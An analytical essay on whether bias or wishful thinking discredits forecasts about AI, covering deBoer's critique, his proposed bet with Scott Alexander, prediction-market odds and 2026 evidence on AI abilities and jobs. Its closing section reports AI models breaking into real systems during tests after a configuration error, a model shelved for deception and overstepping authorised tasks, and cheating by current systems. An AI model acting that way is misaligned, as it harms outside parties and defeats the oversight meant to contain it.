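Motives matter more when we have to take someone's word. Ballantyne (2015) observes in *Debunking Biased Thinkers (Including Ourselves)* that most of our beliefs come to us this way, and that we often reject what people tell us by attributing a bias to them. We can use Bayes' rule to calculate how much a bias weakens someone's testimony as evidence. Suppose we give a forecast a 10 percent chance of being right, and an expert then tells us it is right. The table compares three such experts.

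| Says so if right | Says so if wrong | Likelihood ratio | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20% | 4 | 31% |
| 80% | 50% | 1.6 | 15% |
| 80% | 80% | 1 | 10% |

The expert in the bottom row wants a great change so badly that she would predict one whether or not it was coming, so her prediction is not evidence either way. The probability therefore stays at 10 percent. Discovering her motive removes the support her prediction seemed to give, but it is not evidence against a great change.

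Additional testimony helps only if it is independent. Two experts from the top row would together raise a probability of 10 percent to 64 percent, but two people with the same wish or the same employer may count for little more than one. DeBoer makes this kind of argument in *What Do Ezra Klein and Miranda July Have in Common?* (2025). The journalist Ezra Klein had said that person after person was telling him that human-level AI was close. DeBoer replies that every one of them had a financial interest in giving that impression. If so, their agreement is much weaker evidence than their number suggests. DeBoer also sees a longing for deliverance in Klein, whom he considers sincere but "too eager to believe". Such a longing is far harder to establish than a financial interest.

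An argument that readers can check for themselves does not depend on its author's honesty or state of mind. Konstantinou reports that the science writer Adam Becker has made nearly the same charge as deBoer, that worry about extinction can be enjoyable escapism and that doomers and utopians share a faith in godlike AI. But Konstantinou thinks dismissing the doomers would be a mistake, and he examines the reasoning in the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. They hold that a superintelligent system with almost any goal would try to gain power. He objects that seeking some power does not imply seeking all of it, just as his own desire to cross a street does not compel him to conquer the city.

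Motive can still affect which arguments reach us. People who want a conclusion to be true search harder for reasons to accept it, so readers may see a one-sided selection of arguments, even if each one looks sound. The remedy is to look for the missing arguments. Some people who work on AI risk share this concern. *Motivated reasoning, confirmation bias, and AI risk theory*, by an alignment researcher who used to study bias in intelligence analysis, lists motivated reasoning among the main sources of confirmation bias and discusses its implications for thinking about AI risk.

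### The motives of sceptics

Kahane notes that both sides of a dispute can be open to debunking, and several writers have tried to debunk the sceptics. Karpf, in *Weighing in on Casey Newton's "AI is fake and sucks" debate*, describes "The phony comforts of AI skepticism", an essay in which the technology journalist Casey Newton argued that one camp of sceptics was immune to evidence. In *The rise of AI denialism*, Louis Rosenberg, who runs an AI company, explains public doubt as the first stage of grief, brought on by the fear that machines will take away humanity's "cognitive supremacy". Mind Matters' *Heavens! Are You an AI Denialist?* (2026) replies that people who call someone a denialist no longer have to grapple with that person's views. The Motte contributor made the same complaint from the other side.

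DeBoer's outlook has comforts of its own. If nothing much is going to change, a writer's skills and habits keep their value. He also seems to enjoy playing the sober adult, since he says the sceptical view is "less fun" and that this is why some people have to state it. TIME's *Why Silicon Valley’s Vision of the AI Future Should Worry You* (2026) gives a wider definition of eschatology, which covers any set of beliefs about where things are headed and what that implies for the present. By that definition, deBoer has an eschatology too.

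DeBoer's best answer is that mutual suspicion helps his case. If wishful thinking on both sides means we should disregard everyone's testimony, we are left with the prior probability, and deBoer thinks the best bet anyone can make is that "tomorrow will be more or less like today". He is right about tomorrow, but the bet gets worse over a lifetime, and the imaginary traveller he sent from 1910 to 1960 would have lost it.

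### A forecast that fitted the pattern and came true

A theory that explains both hope and fear as escape will fit any forecast of great change, including a correct one. In 1932 the physicist Leo Szilard read *The World Set Free*, a novel by H. G. Wells in which atomic bombs destroy the great cities and the survivors set up a world government. Wells had lectured in London on the risk of global disaster at the start of the century, according to the foreword to *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Bostrom and Cirkovic 2008). In 1933 Szilard, by then a refugee from Nazi Germany, conceived the nuclear chain reaction and saw that it might yield both abundant energy and terrible weapons. The theory would fit his forecast, since he had every reason to want a different world and had recently read a story in which catastrophe leads to utopia, but atomic bombs did destroy two cities in 1945.

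DeBoer can fairly reply that an explanation of why such forecasts appeal to people should cover true forecasts too. He could add that Szilard had a physical argument as well as a novel. If an atom that absorbs one neutron gives off two, the reaction multiplies, and other physicists could look for an element that behaves this way. The second reply is better, and it means deciding the question on the evidence, as the Motte contributor had asked.

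The symmetry between doomers and boosters can be explained without a hidden wish. West Coast Stat Views' *AI doomsters and Dial F for Frankenstein* (2026), by another sceptic, treats them as rival sects of one movement that agree change will be "big and soon" but disagree about whether it will be wonderful. People can observe both the size and the speed of change.

Psychologists could also test for the wish to escape ordinary life by asking whether people who are weary of it give higher odds to AI catastrophe or AI paradise than equally well-informed people who are content. Daniel Dashnaw Couples Therapy's *The Apocalypse Gap* describes a study that asked more than 1,400 American adults how they imagine the end of the world and examined how those beliefs affect their responses to global risks. To support deBoer's claim, research would also have to link dissatisfaction with ordinary life to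 belief in forecasts about AI.

### Failed prophecies as evidence

DeBoer places AI in a long line of expected transformations. Christians divide history at the sacrifice of Jesus, and Muslims await the Mahdi. Followers of the Maori movement Pai Mārire looked to the archangel Gabriel to cleanse their land of European influence. A Xhosa girl persuaded her people that slaughtering their cattle would drive out the British, and a famine followed. The Jacobins expected a republic of virtue and reason. DeBoer also includes the Human Genome Project, which very clever people thought would transform medicine. He calls it notoriously underwhelming.

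This part of deBoer's argument bears on truth as well as motive, because a long run of failures by one kind of claim is evidence against the next claim of that kind. If a hundred such prophecies had failed and none had come true, Laplace's rule of succession, a standard way of estimating from a track record, would give the next one a chance of about 1 in 102. But that estimate depends on whether AI forecasts belong with religious prophecies or with predictions about steam engines and electric light.

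Some of deBoer's own examples are doubtful failures. The Jacobins never got their republic of virtue, but the old regime did fall, and Mounk opens his essay with the French Revolution as a transformation that few people saw coming. Alexander says the cost of sequencing a genome fell from about $100 million in 2000 to around $100. The embryo screening he describes depends on cheap sequencing, and deBoer says the screening could be a big deal, so the predictions about the genome may only have been early. Predictions of human extinction raise a separate difficulty, because people can only look back on the ones that failed.

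DeBoer's best answer is that every believer in a coming transformation has claimed to be the exception. Anyone who wants to treat AI as an exception therefore needs to point to something the earlier prophets lacked. Machines whose abilities outsiders can test are a good candidate, since the Xhosa prophecy offered nothing testable like that. Those abilities support some forecasts much better than others. The claim that AI will take over a good deal of office work is fairly close to what people can test, but the end of ageing by 2070 is far beyond it, so deBoer's list should count for more there.

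James Hughes, then a director of the World Transhumanist Association, had already accepted much of this history in *Millennial tendencies in responses to apocalyptic threats* (2008). He finds the millenarian impulse in secular movements too, and names revolutionary socialism and fascism, which appealed to science or the state instead of prophecy. DeBoer, a Marxist, ends his list with the Jacobins. Hughes thinks hopes and fears about new technology show the same patterns, which can lead people to underestimate a catastrophic risk as well as to exaggerate it, or to become fatalistic about it. Detecting millenarian thinking in a forecast therefore doesn't establish whether the forecast overstates or understates the risk. Hughes wants people to learn to recognise these biases so that they can separate "grounded assessments" of risk from cultural baggage.

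### Rejecting both forecasts without a theory of motive

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor rejected both utopia and doom in *AI as Normal Technology*, published in April 2025, four months before deBoer's essay. They say that both visions tend to treat AI as something like a separate species. They offer their own view as a description of current AI, a prediction about its foreseeable future and advice on how to treat it.

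Narayanan and his co-author argue from how technologies spread. Narayanan's slides, *AI as Normal Technology*, separate invention, innovation and diffusion. Researchers invent a method, such as the language model. Companies turn it into products, such as an AI code editor. People then start to use the products, and only later adapt their behavior to them. Narayanan sees a big gap between models and products, and warns that testing a model does not show whether a product built on it is useful. Rapid progress in the laboratory could therefore change daily life slowly. In a later guide in their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology, the two told readers that they might not have understood the thesis if they had come to accept it because OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed them.

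Critics can attack this argument without discussing its authors' motives. *AI is Not Normal Technology* agrees that the effects may arrive gradually at first, but denies that a gradual start makes AI continuous with past technologies. Mounk also accepts that adoption is slow. He says AI already matches the most skilled doctors at many tasks, but regulation and the profession's interests have kept medical practice much as it was. He thinks it would be foolish to expect those barriers to hold forever.

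"AI as Normal Technology" also gives deBoer less support than its title suggests. Narayanan and Kapoor count electricity as a normal technology, while deBoer treats electrification as a model of epochal change, one that anyone could see by looking down on a town from a hill at night. AI could therefore be normal in their sense and still end the ordinary life that he expects to continue.

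## The wager and the evidence of 2026

Early in 2026, in *The Machine God's Existence Would Insist Upon Itself, Wouldn't It?*, deBoer said he no longer wanted to hear what AI was going to do and would accept only proof of what it was doing now. He still looks for psychological motives. He finds longing in almost everything the columnist Ross Douthat has written, from a memoir of Harvard to a book about chronic illness, and suggests that it also explains Douthat's excitement about Moltbook, a forum where AI programs post messages to one another. But deBoer's main argument is about evidence. He thinks a technology as important as fire or electricity would need no more advocacy than indoor plumbing does. Nobody writes wounded essays on the importance of plumbing, because anyone who lost it would notice at once.

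One reader replied that the car had not proved its importance in 1880 either. DeBoer's own history supports this point. He wrote in 2025 that cars had transformed the American landscape within a quarter-century of reaching the mass market. ChatGPT was little more than three years old.

### Seventeen conditions

In February deBoer offered Scott Alexander a bet of $5,000 that AI would not meaningfully disrupt the American economy in the next three years, with payment due on 14 February 2029. According to the opening of the offer, which a reader copied into a discussion on Astral Codex Ten, he picked Alexander partly for his interest in prediction markets, which rest on the idea that people forecast better with money at stake. In *AI and the Economy*, the economist Arnold Kling quotes deBoer's reason for using economic measures. DeBoer argues that AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly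 a machine that can do most of what people can do) has no scientific definition, so its promoters can keep redefining it, whereas anyone can look up the unemployment rate.

DeBoer wins only if all 17 of his conditions hold. The table lists seven of them, with odds from *Will the US economy still be "normal"*, a set of questions on Manifold, a website where people bet play money on future events.

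| Measure | What deBoer needs | Odds on Manifold, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Unemployment | 18% or lower | 89% |
| Real GDP | between 30% below and 35% above its February 2026 level | 86% |
| Growth in output per hour | no more than 8% in any year or 20% over three years | 78% |
| S&P 500 share index | between 60% below and 225% above its February 2026 level | 87% |
| Jobs in professional and business services | down by no more than 35% | 87% |
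| Jobs for software developers, accountants, lawyers, consultants and writers, combined | down by no more than 45% | 85% |
| Jobs in any one official occupational category | down by less than 50% | 71% |

Several of the ranges have both lower and upper limits, so deBoer would lose if the economy either collapsed or boomed. They are also very wide. The economy could grow 10 percent a year for three years and stay within the GDP limit. The productivity limit is much tighter, at about 6 percent a year, but that is still roughly three times the recent American rate. For GDP to rise 35 percent while output per hour rose only 20 percent, Americans would have to work about an eighth more hours, so an AI boom would almost certainly exceed the productivity limit first.

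Many readers thought 18 percent unemployment was so high that deBoer could not lose on it. A commenter under Kling's post, apparently deBoer himself, replied that he had understood AI was about to put huge numbers of people out of work. He added that unemployment had reached about 15 percent only a few years earlier (in April 2020, during the pandemic) for reasons unrelated to AI, and that he had found it hard to set limits that an ordinary catastrophe would not break. The conditions don't mention causes, so a war or a financial crash could still cost him the $5,000.

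The last condition in the table is the most likely to fail. DeBoer wrote that no "BLS occupational category" would lose half its jobs, but he did not define "category". The Bureau of Labor Statistics sorts workers into 22 major groups, which it divides into roughly 800 detailed occupations. If each group and each occupation had a one in 1,000 chance of losing half its jobs within three years, the chance of this happening to at least one would be about 2 percent for the major groups and 55 percent for the detailed occupations.

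Kling calls the condition rash and imagines a tiny category falling from 200,000 jobs to 100,000. In *zeshen's Shortform* on LessWrong, a forum where many people discuss AI risk, the user zeshen sides with deBoer on the other 16 conditions but not on this one. A commenter on deBoer's Substack suggested counting only categories with at least a million jobs, which would have removed most of the problem. As the offer stands, deBoer could lose if machine translation halved the number of interpreters and translators, even if the economy was otherwise normal.

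### Alexander's answer

Alexander wanted more time because his median date for AGI was in the early 2030s and he allowed a few more years for it to affect the economy this profoundly. "If you want to make the same bet for 2036, I'm game," he wrote in a reply quoted in Precariat Musings' *People are now making wagers on when the Singularity will kick off*. TBPN's *Writer Fredrik deBoer bets against AI economic apocalypse* (2026), a summary of an interview with deBoer, described the bet as unsettled on 18 February. Neither man appears to have announced an agreement since.

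According to TBPN, deBoer saw the longer period as a retreat from an extravagant claim to a safer one. He had some reason to be suspicious, because Alexander helped write *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI overtakes human experts within about three years. But other people had made the boldest predictions about jobs, and one of them, Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI division, would have been a more suitable opponent for a three-year bet. Precariat Musings quotes him as saying in February 2026 that AI would fully automate most white-collar tasks within 12 to 18 months.

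Alexander set out his forecasts in *My AI Opinions* in June 2026. He defines AGI as AI able to do 90 percent of knowledge-work jobs, and gives it a 25 percent chance of arriving by 2027, 50 percent by 2034 and 75 percent by 2045. He also gives a 25 percent chance that AI will actually be doing half of all knowledge work within three years of AGI's arrival, and a 50 percent chance that it will within ten.

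A reader of Astral Codex Ten multiplied Alexander's two 25 percent figures and got a 1 in 16 chance that AI would be doing half of knowledge work by 2030, almost a year after deBoer's bet ends. By those numbers, Alexander would have been foolish to take the three-year bet at even odds unless he expected to win on something small, like the occupational condition. The same method, with a rough interpolation between his figures, gives about a 20 percent chance by early 2036. His counter-offer therefore makes sense only if he thinks a much smaller disruption would break at least one condition, which is plausible with 17 of them.

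The June essay also contains arguments, which deBoer had found missing from Alexander's article on embryos. Alexander's case for an early date relies mainly on work by METR, an organisation that measures the length of tasks AI systems can complete by how long they take humans. As reasons for a later date, he considers shortages of computing power and the possibility that AI systems cannot learn on the job. He also makes his dates later to allow for what he calls the "Nothing Ever Happens heuristic", which is close to deBoer's rule of thumb. He may still want a singularity, but he now explicitly allows for being wrong about it.

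### What the odds mean

Leaving aside the occupational condition, Kling gave deBoer about a 60 percent chance of winning. He expected many or all of the limits to break within six or eight years. On 23 February, traders in the Manifold market *Would Freddie deBoer win his proposed bet with Scott Alexander?* put the chance that all 17 conditions would hold at 61 percent.

The 61 percent chance that all the conditions hold is much higher than their separate prices would imply if they were independent. If each of 17 independent conditions had a 90 percent chance of holding, all of them would hold with a probability of 0.9<sup>17</sup>, or about 17 percent. Multiplying the actual April prices gives only 8 percent. The traders evidently expect the conditions to hold or fail together, which is reasonable, since whatever pushed unemployment above 18 percent would probably damage share prices and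 incomes too. The joint probability cannot exceed that of the least likely condition, which was 71 percent, so 61 percent is not far below the maximum.

The prices near 90 percent may also be too low. A trader who buys at 90 ties up play money until 2029 for a small gain, which gives people little reason to push the price higher. One trader thought that no condition except the occupational one had more than a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing. If that is right, the 61 percent mostly reflects guesses about what deBoer meant by "category".

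A win for deBoer in 2029 would be weak evidence about AI's long-run effects. Suppose AI will eventually change American life as much as electricity did, but over several decades. DeBoer might then have an 80 percent chance of winning. If AI is going to disappoint everyone, his chance might be 95 percent. A win would therefore favour disappointment by a ratio of only 95 to 80, or about 1.2. A loss would be stronger evidence, favouring transformation by 20 to 5, as long as AI caused the loss.

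Other people have since agreed to a bet with simpler terms. Marginal Revolution's *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) reproduces their August bet on whether American GDP per head will grow by at least 15 percent within one year by the end of 2033. The bettors measure growth from the previous peak, so a rebound from a recession would not count. William MacAskill, who had argued that we probably don't live at the most influential time in history, put $10,000 on fast growth. His side staked $60,000 in all against $240,000, so it should expect a profit if the chance of such growth is above 20 percent.

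*My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, by the economist Bryan Caplan, describes a bet that pairs utopia and catastrophe much as deBoer does. Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, wins $5,000 if world output in any year up to 2044 is at least four times its 2024 level, or at most half of it. Otherwise he pays Caplan $1,000. Karnofsky covers both outcomes because he expects AI to make things "extremely crazy" and is unsure in which direction. He is forecasting the size of the change, which a person can do without wanting either outcome.

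A bet of this kind cannot show why someone holds a belief. A person who longs for a singularity and one persuaded by METR's graphs would both be willing to bet on 2036, and they would win or lose together. Betting money is some evidence that people believe what they say, but deBoer has never claimed that Alexander is lying.

### What AI could do by the end of 2026

In November 2023 deBoer asked to see something AI could already do that people could not. Mathematics now offers clear examples. On 2 December 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, posted a five-page paper that settles the invariant subspace problem, as Matemáticas y sus fronteras (December 2026) reported in *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* The problem concerns linear operators, which are rules for transforming a space, here one with infinitely many dimensions. Mathematicians had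 wondered for decades whether every bounded operator on such a space must map some smaller closed part of it into itself. An Anthropic model constructed an operator that does not, and computer proof checkers accepted a formal version of the argument.

A week earlier OpenAI had released AI solutions to what the researcher Sophie Huiberts, in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* (November 2026), calls the two big open problems in optimization. Nobody had found these proofs despite decades of trying, which should satisfy any reasonable version of deBoer's 2023 demand, even if a person might have found them eventually.

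The proofs also make his 2025 statement that language models "don't reason" much less useful. He based it on how the models work and said that what they can do is beside the point. He is free to reserve the word "reasoning" for something that happens in human minds, but then we can no longer infer from its absence what the machines will fail to do. He had made that inference himself, giving ChatGPT's loss at chess to a 1978 games console as an example of what happens to a system that cannot reason.

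In a footnote to the same 2025 essay, deBoer described a future in which language models disappoint. Adding computing power stops producing large gains, chatbots stop improving, and coding assistants edit programs but do not write whole ones. He called this future chancy but perfectly plausible, and gave no dates. So far, the evidence is against it. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR found that the length of software task AI can complete half the time was doubling about every 3.6 months. It had risen from about an hour in March 2025 to as much as 27 hours. A technical lead who commented on Alexander's June forecasts said that senior engineers at their company no longer wrote code by hand.

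DeBoer was more accurate when he predicted that people would have to keep checking the machines' work. The same technical lead complained that everyone now spent about a third of their time reviewing code. AI wrote most of the production code at Google DeepMind, but about 88 percent of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026). The predictions in *AI 2027* have also been too early. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), by the same forecasters, estimates that events are moving about 70 to 90 percent as fast as the scenario predicted, which is still very far from a plateau.

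The Remote Labor Index comes closer to ordinary work. It gives AI agents real freelance projects and counts how often the result is at least as good as a professional's. Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025), when the best agent succeeded on 2.5 percent of projects. Anthropic reported 41.3 percent in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026). An employer would not keep a freelancer who failed on nearly three projects in five, so Suleyman's forecast still looks too bold with two to eight months of his period left. But such a large rise in 13 months is hard to describe as refinement.

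### Jobs and daily life

The labour market has changed much less. American unemployment was 4.0 percent in November 2026, according to HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (December 2026). It would have to rise by 14 percentage points in a little over two years to break deBoer's limit.

Researchers disagree about whether AI has begun to harm young workers. In a study whose title begins *No Widespread Displacement*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (August 2026) found that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 percent below that of their peers. The Banque de France reported in *Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people* (October 2026) that permanent hiring of young people in France has fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but that total headcount has not discernibly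 fallen. Statistics Canada found that youth hiring had also dropped in jobs with little exposure to AI, as Head Topics (November 2026) reported in *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline*. This suggests that something other than AI caused at least part of the decline.

So deBoer has been wrong about what AI would be able to do, but right so far about how little it would change most people's lives. He would probably care more about the effect on people's lives. In *We Are (Still) Living in the Long Boring*, also from 2026, he measures progress by things like the share of income families have to spend on food, which a proof about infinite-dimensional spaces does not reduce. In February, Zeshen expected much the same split. Models would beat benchmarks faster than the optimists hoped, while the benchmarks became less and less informative about the real world.

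The split may not last. Narayanan and Kapoor, who describe AI as a normal technology, also predict a long delay between AI's abilities and their effects. So does Alexander, who thinks it is as likely as not that AI will need ten years or more to take over half of knowledge work after it becomes able to do nearly all of it. All of them would expect the economy to still look normal in 2026. In June, traders on Alexander's *Manifold Creator* page gave a 42 percent chance that, by 2028, American growth, unemployment or productivity will visibly depart from its trend in a way that most economists attribute to AI. That question is a better test for the first signs of an effect than deBoer's 18 percent.

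### Evidence about the danger

The labour statistics don't show whether AI might kill everyone, but doomers can now cite incidents as well as arguments. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) examined four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had given the models internet access. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt at concealment.

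These cases show that current systems can do real damage while carrying out an assigned task, and that one human mistake can remove the barrier meant to contain them. They do not show a system that wanted power for itself or resisted people who tried to stop it. The incidents include none of the four things deBoer says the doomer scenario needs. But the danger in the paperclip example is a capable system pursuing its goal with too little regard for anything else, and the models in these tests behaved a little like that. Extinction would still require far more powerful machines.

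In the same month, OpenAI shelved a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after it fell short in the company's safety tests. The Wall Street Journal reported more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks, according to *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, September 2026). A doomer can cite this as a sign that stronger models are harder to control. DeBoer could answer that the tests worked and the company held the model back.

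In his June essay, Alexander estimates a 20 percent chance that the first AIs humans could no longer stop would want to eliminate humanity, assuming companies keep up their present safety efforts. If companies did only what ordinary commercial incentives encourage, he would put the chance at 50 percent. He cites cheating by many current systems as a reason for concern, and the fact that language models have turned out "surprisingly friendly" as a reason for optimism. He admits that he doesn't understand the technical work well enough to judge it, so these figures are much less reliable than an unemployment rate.

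A bet cannot settle this part of the dispute, because nobody would be left to collect after an extinction. The proposed bets would also end too early. In the future Alexander considers most likely, humans lose the ability to stop a hostile AI around the late 2030s or early 2040s. DeBoer could win his bet in 2029, and win again on the terms Alexander offered for 2036, before the period that worries Alexander begins.
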